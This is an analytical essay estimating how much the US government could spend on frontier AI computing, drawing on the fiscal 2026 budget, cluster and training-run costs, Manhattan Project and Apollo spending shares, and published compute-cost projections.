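# How much the US government could spend on frontier AI computing, and what stands in its way

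## The federal budget and the price of frontier computing

Frontier computing means the chips, buildings and power used to train and run the most capable AI models of the day. In the United States, private companies pay for most of it, but the federal government could also spend part of its budget on it. Estimates of the most it could plausibly spend fall between $100 billion and $1 trillion. These are upper bounds, not forecasts of what it will spend.

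In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence its top recommendation. Artificial general intelligence is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates how much computing a program of the same relative size could buy. The paper, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, makes assumptions about prices and chip lifetimes that are a useful starting point for estimating costs.

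### How the federal budget works

The federal government's fiscal 2026 ran from October 1, 2025, to September 30, 2026. Outlays are the money the government pays out in a year, and receipts are the money it takes in, mostly from taxes. The deficit is the difference, which the Treasury borrows. In fiscal 2026, outlays were a record $7.40 trillion and receipts a record $5.40 trillion, according to the Treasury's final figures in BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). The deficit was the largest in five years and the third largest ever.

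Congress sets only about a quarter of federal spending each year. This part, called discretionary spending, includes defense. The rest is mandatory spending and interest on the debt, which the government must pay without a new vote. Mandatory spending is set by standing laws, which entitle anyone who qualifies to benefits such as a Social Security pension or health coverage under Medicare or Medicaid. Unless Congress wrote a special law, money for a government AI project (a program started by the US government that pays for or takes charge of frontier AI development) would come from discretionary spending.

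The best guide to the split between these parts is a February 2026 projection by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that prepares estimates for Congress, as summarized by the House Budget Committee (2026). CBO expected total outlays of $7.4 trillion, which is what the Treasury then recorded, so the split is probably close too. CBO also put those outlays at 23.3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, which implies a GDP of about $31.8 trillion.

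| Fiscal 2026 | Amount | Share of GDP | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlays | $7.40 trillion | 23.3% | Treasury total, from BNN Bloomberg |
| Receipts | $5.40 trillion | 17.0% | Treasury total, from BNN Bloomberg |
| Deficit | $1.99 trillion | 6.3% | Treasury total, from BNN Bloomberg |
| Mandatory spending | $4.5 trillion | 14.2% | CBO projection, from House Budget Committee |
| Net interest | $1.0 trillion | 3.3% | CBO projection, from House Budget Committee |
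| Discretionary spending | about $1.85 trillion | 5.8% | Remainder of the CBO projection |
| GDP | about $31.8 trillion | 100% | Implied by the CBO projection |

One percent of GDP is therefore about $318 billion. The economy at the end of 2026 is probably somewhat larger than the table shows. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which measures GDP, reported in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) that GDP, before adjusting for inflation, grew at an annual rate of 6.2 percent between July and September.

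Two different figures for federal interest costs circulate. The Treasury's debt-service total for fiscal 2026 was $1.36 trillion, about a third more than CBO's net interest. The Treasury total includes interest that the government credits to its own trust funds, such as the one for Social Security. Net interest excludes those transfers and subtracts interest that the government earns, so it is the better guide to what the debt costs the government in payments to others. There was a similar gap in 2025, when the Treasury total was about $1.22 trillion. CRFB (2026), the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for smaller deficits, gives CBO's figure for that year as $970 billion.

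With a deficit of this size, the government would have to borrow for any new program unless Congress raised taxes or cut other spending. In October 2026, the first month of fiscal 2027, the deficit was an estimated $409 billion, according to *Budget Deficit Tops $400 Billion in First Month of New Fiscal Year* (Rainey, 2026). That was $125 billion more than in October 2025, though about $30 billion of the increase was due to the timing of weekends and holidays.

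On large projects, the government can pay out money long after Congress permits the spending. An appropriation is a law that lets an agency commit and spend money for a stated purpose. The agency commits the money by signing contracts, and the Treasury pays the bills as they come due. Only those payments count as outlays. Suppose Congress appropriated $100 billion for AI chips and buildings. The agency might sign contracts for all of it in the first year, while the Treasury paid out $20 billion that year, $50 billion in the next and $30 billion in the third. Newspapers would call it a $100 billion program, but it would add no more than $50 billion to outlays in any single year.

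Appropriations also expire. Rainey notes that Congress has until December 11, 2026 to fund the government for the current year. When Congress misses such a deadline, agencies without money must stop most of their work, as happened in the autumn of 2025. CBO published its *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) for that November only because the House and Senate budget committees had instructed it to, and some of the usual data were missing. A company building a data center over three years does not ordinarily risk losing its whole budget on a fixed date.

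### What frontier computing costs

A training run is the single long computation that produces a model. Its size is measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest run that Berg and Ho knew of in mid-2025, for Grok 3, took about 4 × 10²⁶, some twenty times as many. Runs of this size need a cluster, a large set of AI chips linked to work on one task. Because chips differ in power, analysts often measure clusters in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of a single H100, a chip Nvidia began selling in 2022.

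Most of the money goes on chips and the equipment around them. Berg and Ho assume that this hardware makes up about 80 percent of the total cost of owning a cluster, with buildings, electricity and everything else making up the rest. They also assume that each dollar of hardware buys 22 billion operations per second. An H100 performs roughly 990 trillion operations per second at the 16-bit precision they use, so the hardware cost per H100 is about $45,000. Chips, buildings and power plants are capital spending, which buys lasting assets, while electricity, repairs and salaries are running costs, which recur every year.

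Power plants are cheap by comparison. Berg and Ho estimate that 7.4 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity would cost about $8 billion, or $1.1 billion per gigawatt. (A gigawatt is a billion watts; New York City uses 5.7 gigawatts on average.) Large plants have historically taken around five years to build, and a government in a hurry might pay well above the usual price to get one sooner. Doubling or tripling the cost of the plants would not change the total much.

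Staff costs are harder to estimate. A generous allowance of five thousand people at an average of $1 million each would come to $5 billion a year, which is a lot for a research program but only 5% of a project that spends $100 billion a year. The number of people with the right experience may matter more than their pay. Berg and Ho point out that training GPT-4.5 took OpenAI more time and far more human effort than the company had expected.

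The data-center campus in Abilene, Texas, is the first site of OpenAI's Stargate program and has been partly in operation since 2025. In mid-2025, Berg and Ho put its planned capacity at 3.4 gigawatts over three phases but noted that the plans were changing, so this estimate is for one gigawatt. A server with eight H100s needs 10,200 watts, and cooling and other overheads add about a tenth, so each chip accounts for about 1,400 watts. One gigawatt would run about 710,000 H100s. At $45,000 per chip, the hardware would cost about $32 billion. If hardware is 80 percent of the total cost, the total over the life of the chips would be about $40 billion.

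Suppose one training run occupies all of those chips for 100 days, the length Berg and Ho use. They write off the value of chips evenly over four years. A hundred days is just under 7 percent of four years, so the run uses up about $2.7 billion of the value of a $40 billion cluster. The other 93 percent remains when the run ends, and the cluster can be used for the next model, experiments, or serving customers.

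The dollar figures are rough because Abilene's chips are newer than the H100, cost more apiece and do more computing per watt. The 7 percent share is more reliable, since it depends only on the length of the run and the working life of the chips. A second method gives nearly the same result. If performance per dollar improves by 30 percent a year, as Berg and Ho assume, the cost of replacing a chip's computing power falls by about 7 percent in 100 days. The share would be larger if chips wore out or became outdated sooner. It also covers only the final run, and developers first use the same chips for many smaller test runs to find out what will fail at full scale.

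At the full 3.4 gigawatts, the same method gives a cost of about $136 billion for the campus and about $9 billion for a training run. The campus would exceed the lower end of the $100 billion to $1 trillion range, but the training run would fall far below it.

### Four sums that are easy to confuse

A dollar figure for "an AI project" can therefore be any of four things: the cost of one training run, the price of one cluster, a year's spending, or the total cost of a project over several years. Berg and Ho's scenario includes all four. In it, the government spends $244 billion a year for three years, or $732 billion in total. The annual figure is the share of today's economy that NASA took at the peak of the Apollo program. Four fifths of the total, about $586 billion, buys hardware. All of that hardware goes to one training effort, so $586 billion is also the price of the cluster. A 100-day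 run uses up around $40 billion of the hardware's value. Someone could quote the same project at $40 billion to make it look modest or at $732 billion to make it look reckless.

Only annual spending can be meaningfully compared with GDP or the federal budget, because both are annual amounts. Spending $1 trillion on frontier computing in a single year would take 3.1 percent of GDP, equal to more than half of all discretionary spending. Spread evenly over five years, it would be $200 billion a year, or 0.6 percent of GDP. The five-year program is large, but it would spend less each year than the one Berg and Ho describe.

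Training a frontier model requires a whole cluster for the length of the run, so someone must first pay for the cluster. A company that already owns one can count the cost of a run as a few billion dollars of depreciation. A government that owns none would have to pay the full price of a cluster, unless it found an owner willing to rent one out.

### Three forms a government AI project could take

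How much of a cluster's cost the federal government pays depends on who owns the cluster. In a government-run laboratory, the government buys the chips, constructs the buildings and pays the researchers. It pays the full price of the cluster, most of it before the first large model is finished, and keeps the chips' remaining value afterward. The Department of Energy already provides supercomputers at its national laboratories in roughly this way, although contractors manage most of those laboratories.

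Under a contract with companies, the government pays for a result, such as a trained model or a block of computing time, and the companies keep their clusters. If suitable clusters exist, this could be far cheaper than buying one. Renting one gigawatt of Abilene for 100 days would cost about $2.7 billion plus the owner's profit, compared with about $40 billion to buy and run it. The saving shrinks if the government wants something no company has built, or wants to keep other customers off the machines. A supplier that builds for one buyer will ask that buyer to commit for most of the chips' working life, and the contract then costs about as much as ownership.

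In the remaining form, private companies own and operate the computing facilities, and the government uses public money or guarantees to get more built. It could give grants or tax credits, lend directly, or promise to repay a company's lenders if the company fails. The budget cost can be a small fraction of the construction it supports, because federal accounting records a loan guarantee at the loss the government expects rather than the full amount of the loan. If officials guaranteed $100 billion of borrowing for data centers and expected to lose 5 percent, the budget cost would be $5 billion. The government would still bear the risk of larger losses, and a collapse in demand for AI computing would probably hit many of the borrowers at once.

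Berg and Ho leave open how far their project would rely on private companies, but part of its definition is consolidation, which means bringing the computing of several companies under one project. They estimate that this would give the project four to five times as much computing as the largest single effort has, even if the government bought no new chips. They also expect officials to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president put government orders ahead of others and direct the supply of materials. Presidents invoked it more than a hundred times during the COVID-19 pandemic. The government can use the act to have its orders for chips or turbines filled first, but it still has to pay for them.

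## How much of the economy past national projects took

Most estimates of what the government could spend on frontier computing start from the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, which landed astronauts on the moon. They usually apply each project's share of GDP to today's economy, but published shares conflict. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, gives 1 percent for the Manhattan Project and about 0.5 percent for NASA during Apollo. Berg and Ho give peaks of 0.4 percent for the Manhattan Project and 0.8 percent for Apollo. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, put both at about 0.4 percent a year. At today's GDP, the difference between 0.4 percent and 1 percent is about $190 billion a year.

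Official GDP figures explain nearly all of the differences. The U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables* list GDP, and total outlays as a share of GDP, for each fiscal year since 1930. Until 1976 the fiscal year ran from July to June, so fiscal 1966, Apollo's peak year, began in July 1965.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project ran from 1942 to 1946. Its planners first expected to spend about $148 million by 1944, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), but the final cost was about $2.2 billion. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* counts $1.89 billion through the end of 1945, including $1.19 billion at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and $390 million at the plutonium works in Hanford, Washington.

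Carey's figure of 1 percent comes from a 2017 report for Harvard's Belfer Center by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, who divided the project's three-year cost of $2 billion by GDP in 1945. Official GDP for that year was $221.4 billion, so the result is 0.9 percent. Carey treats the result as the project's peak annual rate, although it compares three years of spending with one year of output. Dividing the $2 billion by the combined GDP of 1943, 1944 and 1945 gives 0.33 percent.

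The true peak is harder to establish because nobody seems to know what each facility cost in each year. The Congressional Research Service puts spending in the peak year at 0.4 percent of GDP and 1.0 percent of federal outlays. It names 1946 as that year, which is almost certainly a mistake, because outlays were 24.8 percent of GDP in 1946 and 1 percent of them would have been only 0.25 percent of GDP. In 1944, outlays were 43.6 percent of GDP, so 1 percent of them was 0.44 percent of GDP, which rounds to the reported 0.4 percent. Brookings names 1944 as the year of highest spending, and a graph of monthly expenses in Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* peaks around the same time.

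The project therefore spent about $0.9 billion in its most expensive year, though for a few months it spent faster than that. By mid-1944 it was spending $100 million a month, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. A full year at that peak rate would have cost $1.2 billion, or 0.57 percent of GDP.

### Apollo

Estimates of Apollo's share of GDP differ mainly because some cover only the moon program and others cover all of NASA. For fiscal 1966, the NASA history *Chariots for Apollo* lists $2.97 billion for Apollo and $4.51 billion for the agency. GDP that year was $752.9 billion, so Apollo took 0.39 percent and NASA as a whole took 0.60 percent. Chessen and Martell's figure of 0.4 percent matches the share for Apollo alone.

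Carey uses the larger sum but divides it by $815 billion, the World Bank's GDP figure for calendar 1966, and rounds the resulting 0.55 percent down. The calendar year began six months after the fiscal year, while the economy was growing fast, and statisticians have since revised 1960s GDP upward.

Berg and Ho show no source for their 0.8 percent, which would require NASA to have spent about $6 billion. They most likely used outlays, since NASA paid out about $5.9 billion in fiscal 1966, or 0.8 percent of GDP. The $4.51 billion is funding for that year, and it probably leaves out construction and salaries. Total funding for 1966 must have been higher, because Congress gave NASA $4.97 billion for fiscal 1967, when the agency's budget was already past its peak.

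Estimates of Apollo's total cost have a similar gap. The Congressional Research Service puts the program at $19.4 billion from 1960 to 1973. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts it at $25.8 billion, including $5.2 billion for ground facilities, salaries and overhead. If those costs made up the same share of the program in 1966 as over its whole life, including them would raise Apollo's peak to about $3.7 billion, or 0.5 percent of GDP. The Planetary Society counts the contracts NASA signed each year, not outlays.

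| Source | Published share | What the figure measures | Recomputed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, Manhattan | 1% | Three years of cost over GDP in 1945 | 0.33% a year, 1943–45 |
| Congressional Research Service, Manhattan | 0.4% | Cost in the peak year over GDP in that year | 0.44% in 1944 |
| Carey, Apollo | 0.5% | NASA funding over calendar-year GDP | 0.60% in fiscal 1966 |
| Berg and Ho, Apollo | 0.8% | Probably outlays of all NASA | 0.79% in fiscal 1966 |
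| Chessen and Martell, Apollo | 0.4% | Apollo funding alone | 0.39%, or about 0.5% with overhead |

The best figures for peak annual spending are about 0.4 percent of GDP for the Manhattan Project and 0.4 to 0.5 percent for Apollo. Chessen and Martell write as if the programs took 0.4 percent every year, but both averaged 0.22 percent, the Manhattan Project over five fiscal years and Apollo, including overhead, over fourteen years. A program that spent 0.4 percent of GDP every year for a decade would be larger than either.

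Adjusting for inflation gives much smaller totals than adjusting for the size of the economy. The Planetary Society converts Apollo's $25.8 billion to $309 billion in 2025 dollars, which is roughly what the same goods and labor would cost now. But the economy has grown much faster than prices. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* estimates that a program taking the same share of the 2019 economy would have cost $641 billion. In the 2026 economy, it would cost close to $1 trillion over fourteen years.

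### Larger and smaller efforts

The government has spent far more on some other national efforts than on the Manhattan Project or Apollo. The shares below are rounded more coarsely than those above, and those for highways, vaccines and pandemic relief are rough calculations from the headline sums.

| Effort | Peak share of GDP | Duration | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War defense | More than 40% | 1941–45 | World war |
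| Pandemic relief | About 10% | 2020–21 | COVID-19 and the shutdown of businesses |
| Nuclear weapons after 1945 | Roughly 4.5% in 1952 | Decades | Soviet rivalry and the Korean War |
| Apollo | 0.4–0.5% | 1960–73 | Soviet lead in space |
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% | 1942–46 | World war and fear of a German bomb |
| Interstate highways | About 0.4% | 1956 to the 1990s | None |
| Operation Warp Speed | Under 0.1% | 2020–21 | COVID-19 |

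The St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* shows that the country devoted more than 40 percent of GDP to national defense in 1943 and 1944. The government borrowed most of the money, and the deficit reached 30 percent of GDP in 1943. The atomic bomb was a small part of the war's cost. Brookings puts the Manhattan Project's cost through August 1945 at $20 billion in 1996 dollars, compared with $64 billion for tanks and $3.3 trillion for the war as a whole. Officials added the secret project to an already enormous budget. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank check for the bomb, and the Secretary of War discouraged other members who asked about it.

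Spending on nuclear weapons after the war is harder to measure. Carey puts it at 4.5 percent of GDP for several years, multiplying the weapons' average share of defense spending from 1947 to 1952 (30 percent) by defense spending in 1952 alone (15 percent of GDP). The estimate may be about right for 1952, during the Korean War, but it is too high for the years before. In 1948, total government spending was only 11.6 percent of GDP, so 30 percent of defense spending was less than 3.5 percent of GDP.

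The estimate presumably includes bombers and other means of delivery. Brookings' *Expenditures for U.S. Nuclear Weapons Research, Development, Testing, and Production, 1948-1998* counts only spending by the Atomic Energy Commission and its successor, the Department of Energy, which averaged $3.64 billion a year during the Cold War. If those are 1996 dollars, like the Brookings project's other figures, that is about 0.05 percent of GDP in 1996 and a larger share in earlier years, when the economy was smaller. The cost of an AI project likewise depends on whether it covers only one cluster or also the power plants, the military systems that use the models and the defenses against other countries' models.

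Pandemic relief is the largest peacetime case. Federal outlays rose by about $2.1 trillion between fiscal 2019 and fiscal 2020, or 10 percent of GDP, and most of the increase was relief. This shows that the government can still borrow very large sums within months. But most of the money went straight to households, businesses and state governments, which the Treasury can pay as soon as Congress approves. An agency that buys chips also has to wait for manufacturers to make them.

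Operation Warp Speed, the federal program for COVID-19 vaccines, paid companies to manufacture vaccines before trials had shown that they worked, and promised to buy the doses. D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues report in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations* that the program cut the timeline for a new vaccine from the typical ten years to ten months. It cost about $18 billion, less than 0.1 percent of GDP. The companies already had laboratories, factories and vaccine designs, so public money could have a large effect without paying for an industry from scratch. In this respect, the program is more like a contract with today's AI companies than the Manhattan Project is.

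The interstate highways are the exception to the rule that large sums need an emergency. In 1956 Congress authorized $25 billion over thirteen years, an average of $1.9 billion a year, or 0.43 percent of GDP in fiscal 1957. Construction took decades longer than planned and cost several times as much. The fuel tax provided dedicated funding, and nearly every member of Congress could point to a new road at home. A computing program might win votes the same way by spreading data centers across many states, though residents do not always want them nearby.

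### How far the comparison with AI holds

Drivers still use highways the government built in the 1960s, and dams last even longer. Berg and Ho estimate that chips last about four years, so an owner has to spend a quarter of the purchase price each year to keep a cluster's value from falling. For a government with $400 billion of chips, that would be $100 billion a year, or 0.3 percent of GDP. The cluster's computing power would grow, because the new chips would be faster than the ones they replaced. But staying at the frontier would take nearly as large a share of GDP each year as the Manhattan Project did at its peak, for as long as the government wanted to stay there.

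Apollo spending was more like spending on chips than on highways, because much of it bought equipment with no lasting use. NASA spent $9.4 billion, more than a third of the program's cost, on rockets that each flew once. Congress was willing to pay for such equipment, but only until the program reached its goal. The last Saturn V, the type of rocket that carried astronauts to the moon, flew in 1973.

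The government was also the only buyer of enriched uranium for the bomb and lunar modules for the moon landings. AI chips have many private buyers, and a large government order would raise their price or leave companies waiting for deliveries. The private market also helps the government, because factories and suppliers already exist and the government could sell or rent out the chips if Congress canceled the project. The plants at Oak Ridge had no such second use in 1945.

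It is also hard to say when an AI project would be finished, because the best model in the world in January may be out of date by summer. By contrast, Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, had to deliver a working bomb, and NASA had to land people on the moon and bring them back. By 1973 NASA could state in its budget proposal that Apollo had met its objectives and needed no money for the following year.

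Chessen and Martell go further and argue that there is no finished product to aim for. They expect artificial general intelligence to be a general-purpose technology, like electricity, whose value depends on how widely people use it. They think a secret military project would damage public trust and encourage a race with China that the United States might lose. They prefer Apollo as a model because it was public and civilian, and they would fund education, safety research, shared data and energy as well as AI itself. Their argument is more about how to run a program than about its size, but if Congress spent 0.4 percent of GDP on everything they propose, much less than that would go to computing.

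The most recent criticism comes from Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article for the security site War on the Rocks. Gibbons argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons has won out over at least fifty other analogies for AI and is misdirecting policy. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks analysts have paid too little attention to three parts of the comparison: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself.

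Gibbons finds the analogy partly useful for command and control. The president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can make a similarly consequential decision to release a model. Both arrangements have worried politicians and the public. But nuclear weapons could kill millions of people within half an hour of a president's order, while a released model causes harm later, when large numbers of people use it for purposes such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Gibbons concludes that the government needs time and space to deal with these threats. A government that paid for an AI model and then let the public use it could not control the consequences as it could with atomic bombs, which stayed in its hands until a president ordered their use.

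The best reply is that the analogy can be much looser for estimating spending than for planning how to control AI. Carey, and Berg and Ho, use the old projects only to find out how much the country has been willing to spend on one technical goal. For that purpose, it hardly matters that bombs and models work differently. Berg and Ho add that the precedents and officials' enthusiasm make it unwise to dismiss the possibility of a national project.

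Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, sees the Manhattan Project as mainly one of industrial production. He calculates that about 80 percent of the money went to plants for making bomb-grade uranium and plutonium, and only 4 percent to Los Alamos, the laboratory where scientists designed the weapons. By another breakdown, 73 percent of the total paid for plant and the rest for operations. A frontier computing project would divide its money similarly, with most going to chips and buildings and a small part to researchers.

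I find no such help for the analogy in the politics.

Congress paid for both projects because it feared an enemy, but in Apollo's case the fear faded. By 1966, three years before the first landing, the program had lost much of its support in Congress and among the public, according to *Chariots for Apollo*. Many Americans thought the United States had already won the space race, while the Vietnam War and President Johnson's social programs were competing for the same tax money. NASA asked for $5.58 billion for fiscal 1967, which Johnson cut to $5.01 billion and Congress to $4.97 billion. The cuts barely affected Apollo but reduced funding for the program meant to follow it.

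Historians of wartime research are wary of the comparison for similar reasons. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, note that people who want to copy the wartime effort usually cite the Manhattan Project, although it was one of dozens of programs the government's wartime research office started. They think parts of the model still apply, especially in a crisis, but caution against extending it to other settings.

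Manhattan and Apollo are famous partly because they succeeded, so a fair comparison should include a national effort that went less well. In 1977, four years after the Arab oil embargo, President Carter said that the effort to solve the energy crisis would be the "moral equivalent of war". The government funded research into new energy technology in those years, but the Congressional Research Service found that this research took only 0.1 percent of GDP at its peak in 1980. The research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and its products had to sell in a commercial market. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress created in 1980 to support projects too risky for industry, closed in 1986, after energy prices fell and the Reagan administration withdrew its support. AI has military uses that most energy research lacked, but its goals are also unsettled and its products must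 also sell in a commercial market. In 2026, 0.1 percent of GDP would be about $32 billion a year.

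## Where the range of $100 billion to $1 trillion comes from

Several separate estimates of what the US government could spend on frontier computing fall between $100 billion and $1 trillion, though none of the best-known forecasts gives that range as its own estimate. The range equals 0.3 to 3.1 percent of present GDP. A project that took the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project did at its peak would cost about $127 billion a year, near the bottom of the range.

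The estimates near $100 billion are based on the budgets of past national projects. The $1 trillion figure comes from a projection of what the largest AI computing cluster will cost by 2030. That projection is weaker evidence of how much the government could spend than past budgets are, because it does not show that Congress would pay that much.

### One percent of GDP

In July 2018, Carey asked how long AI experiments could keep growing before they became too expensive for anyone. OpenAI had just found that the computing used in the largest experiments was doubling every 3.5 months. Carey treated the US government as the richest actor that might pay for such an experiment and assumed it could spend up to 1 percent of GDP, then about $200 billion. The largest experiment until then, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, had probably cost about $10 million.

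Carey estimated how long spending would take to grow from $10 million to $200 billion, a factor of 20,000, or 4.3 powers of ten. Computing that doubles every 3.5 months grows tenfold every 0.97 years, but its price was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so spending grew more slowly than computing did. Carey calculated that spending would grow tenfold every 1.13 to 1.39 years and would reach $200 billion in 4.9 to 6.0 years.

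The published formula has a small mistake. It subtracts the yearly fall in prices from 0.97, the number of years a tenfold increase takes, instead of from 1.03, the number of powers of ten gained in a year. The correct growth rate is 1.03 − 1/12 = 0.95 powers of ten a year if prices fall slowly, and 1.03 − 1/4 = 0.78 if they fall fast. At those rates, growing by 4.3 powers of ten takes 4.5 and 5.5 years, so the $200 billion experiment would have come between early 2023 and early 2024.

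The exact limit hardly mattered for Carey's purpose, which was to estimate when the trend must stop. At the corrected rates, spending would grow from $100 billion to $1 trillion in 13 to 15 months, so a limit that was off by a factor of two would change the date little. Carey's limit was off by about that much, since the Manhattan Project peaked at about 0.4 percent of GDP. The same error matters more when estimating how much the government could spend, because it makes the estimate itself wrong by a factor of two.

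*Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) uses the same 1 percent in a much longer forecast. Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train a model that would change the world as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution, and when someone could afford it. According to a summary by Epoch AI, Cotra capped spending on a training run at 1 percent of the largest country's GDP, citing megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project, and assumed that spending would double every two years after 2025 until it reached the cap. If the largest run cost $1 billion in 2025, as Cotra assumed, and GDP grew by 3 percent a year, spending would reach the cap in the early 2040s.

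An early reader objected that multinational companies might do the spending, and that their fortunes depend more on the world economy than on any one country's. The reader thought this could raise the cap about fourfold. Cotra had considered using a share of world output, but would then have wanted a smaller percentage, since people coordinate less well across the world than within something the size of a nation. Cotra chose national GDP for convenience, because it offered more reference points, and acknowledged being unsure about the choice.

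### Smaller shares and the trillion-dollar cluster

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) used 0.4 percent of GDP, then about $80 billion a year. That is below the range, but the same share is now $127 billion. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) describes the Manhattan and Apollo projects as costing about 1 percent of GDP a year, but its scaled figures for them, $60 billion and $140 billion, were only 0.3 and 0.7 percent of GDP in 2020. It allows $10 billion to $100 billion for each of a few large runs a year, and calls higher budgets plausible because technology companies were growing so fast. Google alone already had revenue of about $180 billion.

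The $1 trillion figure comes from *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He started from the cluster that trained GPT-4, which cost about $500 million and had the computing power of about 10,000 H100s. The computing used for the largest training runs was growing by half an order of magnitude (about 3.2 times) a year. At that rate, the largest cluster would grow 10,000-fold between 2022 and 2030, to the equivalent of 100 million H100s. It would need about 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of US electricity production.

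At unchanged prices that cluster would cost $5 trillion. Aschenbrenner gets to $1 trillion by assuming that each dollar buys about 35 percent more computing every year. But over eight years that growth compounds to a factor of 11, which would reduce the cost to about $450 billion. The $1 trillion figure implies a factor of five, which takes a little over five years. Aschenbrenner calls the numbers very rough and expects new power plants to add to the cost, though by the essay's estimate 100 gigawatts of gas-fired plants would add only about $100 billion. On these assumptions the 2030 cluster would cost roughly half a trillion dollars.

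In the same essay, Aschenbrenner puts the peak of the Manhattan and Apollo programs at about $100 billion a year in today's terms, which he calls surprisingly small. The essay therefore contains both ends of the range, but only the $100 billion is based on past government spending. The $1 trillion is the spending needed to continue a trend, and Aschenbrenner expected companies to pay most of it out of AI revenue, with perhaps a national consortium for the largest cluster.

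| Estimate | Published figure | What it pays for | Share of GDP | Same share of 2026 GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey | $200 billion | One experiment | 1% | $318 billion |
| Cotra | 1% of GDP | One training run | 1% | $318 billion |
| Levin and Maas | $80 billion | One year of a national project | 0.4% | $127 billion |
| *Fermi estimate of future training runs* | $60 billion and $140 billion | One year of a national project | 0.3% and 0.7% | About $90 billion and $210 billion |
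| Situational Awareness | More than $1 trillion | One cluster | 3.1% of 2026 GDP | $1 trillion |

Carey and Cotra both capped the cost of a single training run at a share of one year's GDP. This limit is much higher than it looks, because a 100-day run uses up only about 7 percent of a cluster's cost. A run on a $318 billion cluster (1 percent of GDP) would therefore cost about $22 billion. For the run itself to cost $318 billion, the cluster would have to cost about $4.6 trillion, or nearly 15 percent of GDP. One percent of GDP is a sensible limit on a year's spending, but it is too high a limit on a single run to rule out much, unless the run lasts for years or nobody has a use for the chips afterward.

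### How the projections compare with 2026

In 2022 CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, extended the old trend in computing to the point where one model would cost as much as the entire US GDP. If the price of computing stayed the same, that would happen by June 2026. If a dollar bought twice as much computing every four years, it would happen by November 2026, and if the doubling took two years, by May 2027. Spending on that trend grows a hundredfold in about two years, so it would have passed 1 percent of GDP between the middle of 2024 and the spring of 2025.

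CSET meant this as proof that the trend had to break, and suspected that it already had begun to, because GPT-3 was below the trend line. CSET was right about the break, since a run that cost a few billion dollars in 2026 would be about one ten-thousandth of GDP. But it also expected progress to depend far more on efficiency than on larger budgets, and advised policymakers to put more effort into training people than into outspending competitors. Budgets have since grown enormously, though not at the unsustainable rate of the 2010s.

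A year later, Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) made a more cautious projection. It estimated the cost of training 124 AI systems and calculated when the most expensive run would cost more than $233 billion, or 1 percent of US GDP in 2021. The most expensive system in the data, Google's Minerva, had used about $3.3 million of computing. Costs across all systems had grown by a factor of about 3.1 a year, and at that rate the highest cost would reach $233 billion in ten years, by 2032.

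Epoch doubted that this growth would last. The costs of the largest systems had risen by only 0.2 powers of ten a year, so the central forecast used that rate and started from an assumed $380 million in 2025. Costs would then have to grow by a factor of about 610, or 2.8 powers of ten, which takes 14 years at that rate. Epoch gave 2040 as the central date, with a 90 percent chance that the true date lies between 2033 and 2062. The adjustment rested partly on judgment, as Epoch acknowledges.

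Developers rarely publish what a run costs, so a comparison with today relies on estimates. Grok 3, the largest known run of mid-2025, used up about $400 million of hardware if chips last four years, or about $800 million if developers replace them after two, as Epoch assumed. Both figures use Berg and Ho's hardware prices and Epoch's assumption that a run gets 35 percent of a chip's theoretical speed. Epoch's starting guess of $380 million was therefore reasonable, though perhaps a little low.

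The largest runs of 2026 probably cost more. By the method used above for Abilene, a run that filled one gigawatt of chips for 100 days would cost about $2.7 billion, while Epoch's central path gives $600 million for 2026. The limit of 1 percent of GDP is almost 120 times $2.7 billion. If costs grew from $2.7 billion by 0.2 powers of ten a year, they would reach that limit in about 2037, and at 0.49 they would reach it in about 2031. That range is still wide, but it makes 2040 look late.

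Aschenbrenner's forecasts for 2026 have been more accurate. He expected the largest cluster to use about one gigawatt of power and cost tens of billions of dollars, and a gigawatt at Abilene would cost about $40 billion. He also expected worldwide AI investment of about $500 billion, which was too low, though many readers thought it extravagant. The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, now expects companies and governments to spend almost $1 trillion on data centers this year, but the two totals may not cover quite the same things.

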